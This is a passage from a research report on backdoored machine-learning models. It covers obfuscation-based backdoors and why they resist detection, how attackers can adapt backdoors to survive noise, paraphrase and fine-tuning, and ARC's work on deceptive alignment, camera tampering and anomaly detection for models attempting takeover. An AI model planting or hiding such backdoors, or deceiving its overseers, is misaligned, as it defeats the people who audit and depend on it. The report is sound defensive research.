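The hint also has to be short. Given LWE, it is enough for full indistinguishability obfuscation to obfuscate circuits whose complete table of outputs has polynomial size, as long as the obfuscated circuit is noticeably shorter than the table. The obfuscator may take as long as writing out the table would. For a 20-bit input and one output bit, the table has about a million entries, and publishing it would hide the circuit perfectly but save no space.

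LWE alone does not guarantee that the encryptions remain secure once a reader has the hint, so each proposal needs a new assumption. Hsieh and colleagues review what happened to these assumptions, distinguishing attacks, which break an assumption outright, from counterexamples, which show that it fails for certain specially designed choices of its components.

| Assumption | Introduced around | Published weakness |
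|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | 2021 | Counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | 2021 | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | 2021 | Attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | 2022 | Counterexamples |
| Circular security with random opening | 2025 | None found |
| NTRU with equivocal LWE | 2025 | None found |

Private-coin evasive LWE supports a weaker tool called pseudorandom obfuscation, which only has to hide circuits whose outputs look random. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* also breaks a circular version of the assumption that many cryptographers had considered safe. The paper's counterexample to the plain public-coin version requires unnatural parameters.

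Hsieh and colleagues designed circular security with random opening (CRO) to avoid the known attacks, which mostly exploited the hints or what they revealed about the errors in the LWE samples. In several earlier schemes, combining the hint with the samples gives an equation that is only approximately true, and the discrepancy reveals something about the secret errors. In CRO, the hint consists of random numbers that could have produced a particular encryption of zero. The equation is exact, and anyone can already calculate that encryption from the published samples, so multiplying the hint by the samples gives no new information. An attacker would have to combine them in some cleverer way. Nobody appears to have published such an attack by October 2026, but the assumption is little more than a year old.

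*Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) offers another proposal that has not been broken so far. It relies on NTRU, a lattice problem from the 1990s, and on equivocal LWE, which is new. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025, revised May 2026) still describes all lattice-based candidates as dependent on non-standard assumptions, many of them broken.

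Branco and colleagues' main result is that an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions, of a kind they call average-case iO, would give iO for all circuits if LWE is subexponentially hard. This matters for ARC's attacker, who obfuscates only pseudorandom functions. Under that assumption, an attacker who used average-case iO would already have a tool nearly as powerful as general iO. The lattice route in the previous section doesn't need such a powerful tool because it hides only one point of one function.

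### What implementations have achieved

Nobody appears to have implemented the construction by Jain and colleagues. Most early implementations used multilinear maps, whose security proofs have not survived.

Apon and colleagues, who built the first implementation in 2014, obfuscated a function that returns 1 only on one secret 16-bit input and needs just 15 AND gates. On 32 processor cores, obfuscation took about six and a half hours and produced 31 GB of output, and each evaluation took about 11 minutes. (The paper's closing discussion gives 9 hours for obfuscation and 3.3 hours for evaluation, apparently from a slower version.) Doubling the input from 8 to 16 bits made the output 18 times as large. With the parameters they chose, known attacks would need about 2^52 steps to break the scheme, which is too few for serious use. They argued for security only in an idealised model, and because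 they had simplified the scheme, the argument needed an additional hypothesis.

They also published an obfuscated 14-bit function and challenged others to find its secret input. Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues found it in 17.5 minutes on 22 machines by speeding up the evaluation and trying all 16,384 inputs. This did not break the obfuscation, because anyone who can run a function with so few inputs can try them all, however well it is obfuscated.

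By 2017, implementers could obfuscate the AND of 32 bits in 23.5 minutes, at a somewhat higher security level. The obfuscated program took up 11.6 GB, but each evaluation took only 77 milliseconds. But by one estimate, an obfuscated circuit for AES, the standard block cipher, would have taken up 18 petabytes and needed 272 years for a single evaluation. AES has about 35,000 gates and is a natural choice for the pseudorandom function in ARC's proof.

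More recent work on lattice-based obfuscation comes from Machina iO, a team supported by the Ethereum Foundation. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4-bit inputs can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. Suegami (2025) listed limitations of the team's implementation in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*. It encrypted only a fixed key rather than the whole circuit and left out the last step needed for full iO. The team could not prove its first pseudorandom function secure, and its parameters might have been too optimistic. PSE, the foundation's programme that runs the project, set a target of 64-bit inputs for 2026.

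*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) gives a security proof for the theory behind the project. The proof assumes LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and a new assumption called all-product LWE, and it uses an idealised model of hash functions. Suegami argued that the team could avoid the known attacks on evasive LWE by rounding or by choosing the pseudorandom function carefully.

A June 2026 revision makes the last stage of the construction, from functional encryption to iO, at least 2^118 times as fast by its own estimate. It also estimates that this stage takes less than 10^-31 percent of the total evaluation time. If the stage took even a microsecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10^27 seconds, over a billion times the age of the universe. Suegami and colleagues write that iO "remains far from practical".

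Large improvements are still possible. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), the cryptographer Chris Peikert wrote that fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary computation on encrypted data, had become many orders of magnitude faster within a decade, and that obfuscation could probably do the same. Six years later, no implementation is close to fast enough for a firm to obfuscate a neural network.

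### An estimate for a neural network

No one seems to have published the resources needed to obfuscate a neural network, but the size of the circuit to be obfuscated is easy to estimate roughly. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 320 gates, and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes about 160 more, so each multiply-and-add needs roughly 500. A language model with a billion parameters performs about a billion of these operations per token, so its circuit would have about 500 billion gates per token before obfuscation. That is over 30 billion times as many as in the function Apon and colleagues obfuscated, which produced a 31 GB program. A small loan model with 10,000 weights would need about 5 million gates, more than a hundred times as many as AES.

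Garg and colleagues found a way to avoid obfuscating every gate. The firm encrypts its circuit twice with fully homomorphic encryption, under two different keys, and publishes both ciphertexts. The user runs both encrypted copies on the same input and produces a proof that the runs were done correctly. Only the small program that checks the proof and decrypts one of the results needs to be obfuscated.

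The construction uses two keys so that its security can be proved. While the small program holds only the first key, nobody can notice if the second ciphertext changes from an encryption of C₀ to an encryption of an equivalent C₁. Both ciphertexts still give the same answers, so iO hides a switch to the second key. After that, the first ciphertext can change too.

This method makes the obfuscated part independent of the model's size, except through the length of the inputs and proofs. The user still has to run every gate of the model on encrypted data. If an encrypted gate takes ten milliseconds on one processor core, which is typical for some schemes, the small loan model would need about 14 hours per application and key, and the billion-parameter model would need about 160 years per token. Using many cores would shorten these times, but the obfuscated program and the proofs would require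 more computation.

### The theorem and models of a fixed size

ARC's theorem still holds for polynomial-size circuits despite these overheads. It would hold even if an obfuscator turned a circuit of k gates into one of k^10 gates, which would expand a 1,000-gate circuit to 10^30 gates. Jain and colleagues' result gives good reason to believe that iO exists and is secure against ordinary computers. The evidence for iO that resists quantum computers is much weaker, because it depends on assumptions that cryptographers have had little time to attack.

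The theorem establishes much less for a bank with a particular model. By limiting file size, the bank could reject every provably secure obfuscation of a realistic model that anyone could produce today. A dishonest firm could still use heuristic obfuscation, which needs fewer computing resources. Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova (2017), in *5Gen-C*, note that many companies sell products meant to hide the key of a pseudorandom function inside a program, which ARC's attacker also has to do. These products have no security proofs, and attackers routinely break them. Whether the bank could find a backdoor hidden this way would depend on its skill and the firm's.

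The defender can't count on future attacks to make backdoors detectable, though. If someone solved LPN over large fields, the proof by Jain and colleagues would no longer show that iO exists, but this would not give the bank a method for detecting backdoors. An attack on one obfuscator helps only against firms that use it, and another obfuscator might remain secure.

The firm does not need to know which candidate obfuscator is secure. In 2016, Ananth, Jain and colleagues showed how to combine several candidates into an obfuscator that is secure if at least one of them is, assuming that LWE or a Diffie–Hellman problem is subexponentially hard. To win ARC's game, a defender would need an efficient method that works against any obfuscator the attacker might choose, but each attack since 2013 has targeted particular schemes.

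## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan model has a backdoor can still process the model, or every application, so that a backdoor would stop working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to hand washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none. Many such methods rely on some pattern in the correct answers and never inspect the model's code.

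### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 to "immunize" a model by averaging its answers around each input. In the common version, called randomized smoothing, the bank makes many copies of an application, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every field of each copy, runs the model on them and returns the most frequent answer.

In the earlier example of the obfuscated loan model, adding noise of one millionth of a field's range works for the same reason as setting the trailing digits to zero, because it scrambles the digits after the 20th, which hold the seed and the signature. Given the earlier bound on how fast the score can change, the noise hardly ever moves a genuine application's score by more than 0.0005. Only applicants very close to the cut-off could get a different decision.

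Kalavasis and colleagues reply that such defences don't undermine their result, because the backdoors reveal a fundamental vulnerability and an attacker can modify them to resist the defence. One possible modification is to drop the signature and move the seed to the 11th to 17th digits of each field. If the firm also sets the later digits to the middle of their range, more than 99% of the noisy copies still contain the seed, so the backdoor would survive this noise. An amount on a scale up to a million dollars would change by less than $1,000. Without the signature, however, customers could copy the seed into other applications.

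The bank can respond by adding more noise only if the original model tolerates it. With noise of a thousandth of each field's range, the same bound allows the score to move by 0.1 for every standard deviation, which could reverse many honest decisions. Smoothing therefore works only if the original model's score varies little over distances larger than the firm's edits.

A theorem from 2019, which Alam and Saalmann explain in their lecture notes, limits what any modified attack can do. Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies of a genuine application receive the same answer, where p is above ½. No edit shorter than

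R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99, R is about 2.33σ.

The length of an edit combines its changes to all fields, so the guarantee weakens as inputs get larger. An edit that changes each of 10,000 pixels in an image by 0.024σ is longer than 2.33σ. The theorem no longer rules out that such an edit would succeed, though it doesn't show that it would.

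The theorem also guarantees only that the smoothed answer is stable, not that it is correct. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a tax authority whose model flags suspicious returns. The model's supplier might sell taxpayers small edits that get their returns approved, or might secretly favour particular people. In the second case, the supplier can corrupt the model's answers in a region around a favoured person's return, so its answers on the noisy copies are wrong too. If a return has 20 fields, a region that spans a fifth of each field's range contains only 0.2^20, or about 10^-14, of all possible inputs, so an accuracy test would miss it.

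### Rewriting a prompt

Rewriting each prompt before a language model receives it is the equivalent of adding noise. In the backdoor based on misspellings, a spelling checker would turn every hidden 1 into a 0, so the decoder would no longer recover the seed. Paraphrasing the prompt would probably also destroy a code that depends on exact wording.

An attacker could try to hide the seed in features that a paraphrase preserves, such as which facts a prompt mentions and in what order. Encoding 128 bits would take many such choices, which may not fit in a short prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume only that the decoder can read an unaltered prompt, so their theorem doesn't guarantee a code that survives rewriting. But nobody has proved that rewriting removes every usable code without changing what the user asked.

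### Backdoors that noise leaves in place

Adding noise to inputs doesn't work against ARC's construction because the original function is pseudorandom, so inputs that differ in one bit have unrelated outputs. A majority vote over the neighbours of the trigger x* therefore gives an effectively random bit, unrelated to the original value f(x*). The vote removes the backdoor, but it also randomizes the correct outputs everywhere else.

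No other efficient removal method would recover the original answers either. Suppose one returned f(x) with probability 60% for both honest and backdoored pairs. A defender in ARC's game could run it and reject whenever its answer differed from the delivered model's. This defender would win 60% of the time, which Christiano and colleagues proved impossible under their assumptions.

The random Fourier features backdoor of 2022 defeats smoothing for a different reason. Its secret vector works wherever the input lies, so it also reverses the decision on nearly every noisy copy, and therefore the majority decision. The secret vector in Bogdanov and colleagues' network likewise works whether or not the bank has added noise to the input.

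### Asking at x + r and r

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the weakness of smoothing by querying the model at random points that may be far from the input. An attacker can corrupt the area around one input without anyone noticing, but corrupting a large share of all inputs would ruin the model's accuracy. The method, which comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors, works only if a rule connects the answer at the input to the answers elsewhere.

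Suppose that inputs are pairs of whole numbers modulo 97 and that the correct function is linear:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 10x₂ mod 97.

At x = (8, 4) the correct answer is 64, but the delivered model M has a backdoor there and returns 0. The bank instead draws a random pair r, say (50, 90), and computes M(x + r) − M(r). The correct answers at x + r = (58, 94) and at r are 47 and 80, and their difference is −33, which is 64 modulo 97.

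This works because f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for every linear function of this kind. r and x + r are each uniformly random, even though together they reveal x. If M errs on 1% of all inputs, the chance that it errs on at least one of the two queries is at most 2%. The bank repeats the procedure with 25 fresh values of r and takes the most common result, which is wrong with a probability of at most about 1 in 100,000. The bound holds for every x, including one the attacker chose, and the bank doesn't need to know whether M(x) was right.

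Low-degree polynomials allow a similar correction. The bank draws a random direction b and evaluates M along the line x + tb at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1, where d is the degree. Along the line, the correct function is a polynomial p(t) with a single variable, and its value at t = 0 is the answer the bank wants. For degree 2,

p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

If M errs on at most one input in 3(d + 1), all the queries return correct values with probability at least 2/3, and, as before, repeating the procedure reduces the risk of error. Alam and Saalmann note that a polynomial in n variables has about n^d coefficients, but the correction only has to determine about d of them.

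### Real-valued inputs

Loan applications contain bounded quantities that do not wrap around like numbers modulo 97. If x and r are both valid applications, x + r may lie outside the permitted range, and even when it doesn't, its distribution depends on x. An attacker could then place errors on inputs the bank is likely to query.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw two points on a line through x so that each point, on its own, is uniform over the permitted region. The bank extrapolates linearly from the model's scores at these points to x, repeats this several times and takes the median. Choosing the points uniformly along the line would not make them uniform over the region. In a 20-dimensional ball, for example, a uniform choice along a radius would put half the points within half the radius of the centre, where only one part in 2^20 of the volume lies.

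This correction magnifies small errors because it extends a line to the centre from two points on one radius that are usually close together. Half the volume of the same ball lies beyond 96.6% of its radius. For n fields, the proof guarantees a score within δ of the correct linear function if the delivered model is within δ/(20n) of that function on most inputs. With 20 fields, guaranteeing a score within 0.04 requires a model that is within 0.0001 on most inputs.

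The attacker can still choose the corrected score within that margin, which matters to an applicant near the cut-off. A second version of the method uses clean labelled data to remove this bias, if the noise in the labels isn't malicious. It also makes the magnification grow more slowly than n. For polynomials of degree d, the magnification is of order (nd²)^d, up to a constant factor inside the brackets, so the model has to be much more accurate to begin with.

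The basic correction needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it makes doesn't grow with the number of fields. But a bank whose scores really were linear in 20 fields could easily relearn them from its own records. Removal saves more work when the correct function is hard to relearn.

### Keeping the list of patterns and discarding the weights

One such case involves functions on n bits, written here as 1 and −1. Every function of this kind is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every parity in its sum has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. The majority of three bits, for example, is

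½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

so it is ½-heavy. It could represent a rule that approves applicants who pass at least two of three checks, while the model's other input bits have no effect.

Suppose the bank's data follow this rule exactly and the delivered model errs on at most 0.17% of uniformly random inputs. These errors change any parity's weight by at most 1/12, so the four parities above keep weights of at least 5/12 in absolute value, and every other parity has at most 1/12. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the four by querying the model. The bank then estimates their weights from its own labelled data and uses the sign of the new sum as its decision.

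The corrected model keeps only the list of four parities from the delivered model, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' general definition of security requires the output to have nearly the same distribution as a clean model chosen without reference to the delivered one. Here the guarantee covers the entire corrected model, and the labels may follow a heavy function only roughly.

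A correct function is (2/n)-heavy if it is a polynomial of degree log n in the bits, as decision trees of depth log n are. The known method of learning such functions from random examples takes about n^(log n) time, whereas removing the backdoor takes polynomial time. This speedup depends on uniformly random inputs, and real loan applications are not uniformly random.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 result by Feldman to show that, for arbitrary distributions, removing a backdoor using only queries to the model cannot in general be more efficient than learning from scratch. Queries also don't help if the correct function is truly random, because each answer gives information about only one input. A bank can test the model's accuracy on clean data, but in general it has to assume that the data have the structure that removal requires. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question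 whether natural language has any structure that would allow this kind of correction.

### Correct answers without a warning

In classification, a defender who can correct a model's wrong answers can also detect them, by flagging any input whose corrected label differs from the model's. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification in their setting. In generative tasks, a question can have many valid answers, so a difference between the defender's answer and the model's does not show that the model's is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attack.

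In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) give a revised version that includes a task based on running time. Each question records a stage in a long computation that more processors cannot speed up. A valid answer to a question at stage ℓ must reach at least stage ℓ + √ℓ. At stage one million, for example, the answer must advance the computation by at least a thousand steps.

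The attacker repeatedly feeds the published model's answers back to it as new questions. Eventually a question reaches a stage beyond the work that went into training, and the model fails on it. The attacker submits that question in encrypted form, so the defender cannot see its stage and has no reason to flag it. The defender can still run the computation on the encrypted question for about a thousand more steps and return a valid encrypted answer.

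The proof assumes several strong cryptographic tools:

- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which the keys are tied to names;
- short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing else;
- problems that parallel computing cannot speed up;
- proofs that a user can extend as a computation continues.

In this setting, defenders train their own models, so the result doesn't concern planted backdoors. It does show that a defender can respond correctly to a malicious input without being able to recognise it. In ARC's game, a defender who can respond correctly can also recognise the malicious input, because the functions return a single bit and the original function determines which bit is correct.

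### Retraining and distillation

A defender with white-box access can also change the weights. Fine-tuning continues training on clean data. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes fine-pruning, which deletes weights that are inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor is concentrated there, and then fine-tunes the model to recover its performance. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), fine-tuning and pruning are effective and don't require knowledge of the trigger.

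Newer backdoors can survive attempts to remove them. In the experiments of *IU* (2026), a backdoor planted with poisoned data kept a high success rate after fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, a method that trains the model to imitate the attention patterns of a fine-tuned copy. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that a backdoor built into a network's structure can survive even a reset of its weights, and that fine-tuning may not affect very rare triggers. Cryptographic triggers are an extreme case, since clean data would almost never contain a valid signature, so training on it would almost never penalise the model's response to one.

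Retraining part of a model does not remove a backdoor planted in weights that the bank keeps. In the random Fourier features model, the bank could replace all the weights that combine the cosines, but the secret vector would still flip the sign of every cosine and so reverse the decision. Retraining the later layers of Bogdanov and colleagues' network leaves the compromised first layer in place.

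In distillation, the bank trains a new model, the student, on the delivered model's answers to ordinary inputs. As in the voting defence, these inputs will almost certainly include no trigger if triggers are rare enough. The firm's change then cannot influence the student, even on a doctored application. This argument covers backdoors that alter a few answers of an existing model, but not the two constructions in the previous paragraph, whose secrets affect the model everywhere.

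The student still learns the original model's ordinary mistakes and makes some of its own. The bank also has to pay for much of the training it wanted to outsource, although it doesn't need labelled data. Training a new model on trusted labelled records would end the bank's dependence on the supplier, but then it would have no use for the purchased model.

The table compares these defences. Several entries are based on how the constructions work rather than on experiments, because nobody appears to have built an obfuscated network to test the defences on. "Structured data" means uniformly distributed inputs whose correct answers are close to one of the function types above.

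| Construction | Noise or rewriting | Self-correction | Fine-tuning or pruning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's pseudorandom function | Fails: neighbouring outputs are unrelated | Fails: no usable pattern | Fails: success would win ARC's game | Fails: no efficient student can learn the function |
| Obfuscated classifier | Works if the model is smooth and the noise destroys the code; larger codes may survive | Works on structured data | Unknown: clean data do not activate the backdoor | Works if a student can learn the original model |
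| Obfuscated language model | Works against misspellings; unknown for codes that survive paraphrase | Unknown: no suitable structure known in language | Unknown: clean prompts do not activate the backdoor | Works if a student can learn the original model |
| Signature check (2022) | Works if the model is smooth and the noise destroys the signature | Works on structured data | Pruning may work: the unit that reports a valid signature stays inactive on clean data | Works if a student can learn the original model |
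| Random Fourier features (2022) | Fails: the secret vector also reverses the noisy copies | Works on structured data | Fails if the hidden weights stay; otherwise unknown | Unknown: the secret affects the model everywhere |
| Bogdanov and colleagues' deep network | Fails: the secret vector also works on noisy copies | Unknown: existing proofs cover other kinds of input | Fails if the first layer stays; otherwise unknown | Unknown: the secret affects the model everywhere |

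## Defending with knowledge of how the model was made

In the impossibility theorem, the defender receives only a circuit f′ and an input x′. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who also had K, the full key from which the attacker built its circuits, would win every time. The defender would compute C_K(x′) and compare it with f′(x′). The two bits agree if f′ is the original function and differ if f′ is the backdoored function and x′ is its trigger.

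An attacker who had to reveal its key would find it hard to lie. Two keys normally give functions that disagree on about half of all inputs, so a false key would match the delivered circuit on 40 random inputs with probability about 10^-12. The exceptions are contrived PRFs in which some pairs of keys give almost identical functions.

Knowing how the model was made would also expose the backdoors in useful models. For the obfuscated loan model of Kalavasis and colleagues, the bank could ask the firm for the unobfuscated circuit and the obfuscator's random bits. It could then repeat the obfuscation and check that the result matches the delivered model gate for gate. An obfuscator never changes what a circuit computes, so a firm with a backdoored model could not produce a clean circuit that passes this check. But the firm would have to reveal the circuit, which it obfuscated to keep secret.

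With random Fourier features, the bank would also have to see how the firm drew the random weights.

### Four variants of the game

One rule that ARC suggests in place of the random trigger is to let the defender see the attacker's computation. Three others, discussed earlier, are a computationally demanding condition on the trigger, an original function learned from a dataset, and a limited computing budget for the attacker.

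Taken literally, this would make the game trivial, because the record of the attacker's computation would include the original function f, and the defender could run f on x′. In deceptive alignment, however, nobody builds the well-behaved model that corresponds to f. The developer can record the data, the intermediate weights and every update, but has no such model to compare against. A more faithful game would need an attacker who produces f* without writing down f. ARC's brief proposal doesn't specify such details.

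If the learner had to be efficient and work from labelled examples, the dataset rule would exclude ARC's own attacker, because no efficient algorithm can learn a PRF from such examples. If the attacker may alter part of the dataset, the game becomes data poisoning, the only one of the four variants that ARC called well studied. The voting defence comes from that setting, and later results by Chornomaz and colleagues and by Kaneko also concern poisoned data.

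A trigger condition that takes a lot of computation to check is closer to deceptive alignment than a random trigger is. For instance, an input might trigger the backdoor only if a certain computation of a billion billion steps returns 1 on it. ARC's attacker would probably still win if no efficient defender could tell triggering inputs from random ones, because only the first step of the proof would change.

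ARC's attacker already runs in polynomial time, so a limit on its computation would have to be tight to make a difference. iO currently takes so much computation that almost any realistic limit would rule it out. The lattice-based keys described earlier would probably take much less.

ARC has since taken up the idea of observing how the model is made, but as a plan for analysing neural networks rather than as a formal game.

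### When training plays the attacker

In ARC's analogy, the training process takes the attacker's place. ARC acknowledges that an attacker without restrictions always wins, but that any particular restriction may be unrealistic. Developers have an advantage as defenders because they can observe their own training runs and keep an honest record of them. A bank that gets its model from a supplier has to trust the supplier's account or repeat the work.

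The key K is a short string that determines the whole original function, and the defender knows exactly how to use it. A training record is harder to use because it consists of a vast number of small changes to weights, and someone would still have to find the information in it that explains the model. ARC therefore claims only that knowledge of training might make detection feasible.

### Latent knowledge and unusual mechanisms

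ARC also wants to learn a model's latent knowledge, meaning facts that the model uses internally but does not report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. A planner then chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally to predict the footage, but it outputs only the footage.

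ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the example of a diamond in a vault. Normally the model predicts footage of a diamond because the diamond is there. If someone plans to put a picture in front of the camera, the model predicts the same footage for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag this case because the internal mechanism behind the prediction is unusual.

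*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested the idea with detectors that compare a model's internal features on new inputs with those seen in training. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not on others.

ARC hopes to describe the usual mechanism with a heuristic explanation, which is an argument in a formal language that accounts for a model's behaviour by its internal structure. It need not be a proof or be readable by people. For example, suppose an AND gate receives two bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2. If nothing suggests a connection between them, a reasonable estimate is that the gate returns 1 with probability 1/4. If both bits are copies of the same input bit, the correct probability is 1/2, and a good explanation would include their common source.

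Before obfuscation, ARC's backdoored circuit f* contains two very different mechanisms. The punctured key determines the output on ordinary inputs, and a stored bit determines it on the trigger. Under the theorem's assumptions, no efficient procedure can reliably flag such a difference for every polynomial-size circuit and every input, because that procedure would win ARC's game. The theorem does not rule out explanations that a developer builds alongside the model, or methods that work only on the kinds of networks that training produces.

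### Prime numbers and hidden triggers

In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), Christiano had already considered whether different mechanisms are always distinguishable. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering. His hardest example was the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random whole number a below n and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n.

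Every prime passes the test. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. A prime n passes for the simpler reason that its only prime factor is n itself, and n − 1 divides n − 1. In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to good-looking footage, primes to real safety and Carmichael numbers to tampering.

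Better tests can tell the two cases apart. For example, 2^280 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and 2^140 leaves a remainder of 67. This makes 67 a square root of 1 modulo 561, which shows that 561 is not prime, because the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1. But mathematicians did not have such tests until the 1970s, and ARC does not know of an automatic way to derive one from the Fermat test. A training process might therefore find the equivalent of the Fermat test without finding anything that separates the two reasons for passing it. Christiano argues that interpretability would then fail along with mechanistic anomaly detection, and developers would need other protection, such as sensors that are harder to tamper with.

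Christiano knew of no function with two clearly different mechanisms for the same output and no known efficient way to distinguish them. He did not discuss obfuscation. ARC's backdoored circuit f* resembles such a function, but a very short program can tell its two mechanisms apart by checking whether the input is x*. No efficient reader can find this program by studying f*, because f* does not reveal x* to them, but the attacker knows x* before building f*. Obfuscation is therefore a counterexample to the claim that one can always find a discriminator by studying the finished circuit, but not to the claim that an efficient one always exists or that one can find it while making the circuit.

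It's also unclear whether an obfuscated circuit still has two mechanisms. Suppose one circuit contains the full key, and another contains the punctured key and the correct stored bit. The slow obfuscator that outputs the first equivalent circuit in a fixed list turns both into the same circuit. If a mechanism is a property of the finished circuit alone, the difference between the two mechanisms no longer exists.

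ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to look for explanations during training. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model. For this to work when training proceeds in small steps, each step must require only a similarly small change to the explanation. Christiano acknowledges that explanations can be larger than what they explain. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in it may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. A search might still find that pattern with no more computation than the simulation takes to produce it. In 2022 he had neither a strong argument that explanations can always be found this way nor a convincing counterexample.

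### The no-coincidence conjecture

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) presents a conjecture that ARC formulated in 2023 to make precise its belief that explanations exist. The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

The conjecture concerns circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits using only reversible gates, so different inputs always give different outputs. Such a circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. Suppose n = 10 and C behaves like a random permutation. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. The expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and the chance of none is about 10^-445.

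Some circuits nevertheless have property P for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, always turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

1. for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

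The advice is meant to point out the structure that makes P unsurprising, but it doesn't have to prove that C has property P. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* uses a version whose second condition applies only to random circuits without property P. Hilton writes that ARC would accept either version, and that it would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had property P.

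Obfuscation is a natural place to look for a counterexample, although Neyman does not discuss it when stating and motivating his conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose to build iO by making small random changes to reversible circuits without changing what they compute, under a new assumption about the pseudorandomness of such circuits. But the conjecture requires only that short advice exists, not that anyone can find it. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could consist of the original circuit, the advice for that circuit and the obfuscator's random bits. The verifier would repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same obfuscated circuit. If this advice is much shorter than the obfuscated circuit, very few random circuits could have advice of this kind.

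This is only a sketch, but it suggests that obfuscation makes explanations hard to find without making them long. The conjecture could still fail for circuits not produced by obfuscation. Neyman writes that if it did, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

### Watching the structure form

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, calls ordinary analysis of a finished model "hopeless in the worst case" if someone could obfuscate its weights. ARC therefore plans to monitor training, identify each new structure as it forms and turn it into advice for an estimator. The estimator would use the weights and this advice to calculate, for example, how likely the model is to fail catastrophically.

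Sampling cannot provide such an estimate for very rare failures, because a test set would almost never contain a trigger. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does, but its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over random weights. Trained weights have structure, which the advice has to describe.

For AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, such advice might consist of the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed, which are in principle enough to reconstruct all its weights. K is a similarly short description of ARC's pseudorandom function. But reconstructing AlphaZero this way would mean training it again, so ARC is considering a series of descriptions in which the longer ones take less time to run.

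In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. Obfuscation would refute the second bet if the explainer had to start from the finished model, but the attacker who makes the backdoored circuit can explain it with no extra work. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

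By then ARC had mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection. An estimator might still help at runtime. Christiano expects that when a model starts trying to take over, the estimator will give a sharply higher probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, though he does not expect it to report the takeover attempt itself.

Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can find the necessary explanations. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he points out that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data. If researchers could also accept the model's good behaviour in tests without explaining it, they would learn nothing about deception from the explanation. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now wants to explain everything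 in a purely computational system and to take only facts about outside data as given, preferring simple facts. He expects a network with a trillion parameters to need an explanation of roughly the same size, learned during training.

### Unreadable networks and obfuscated circuits

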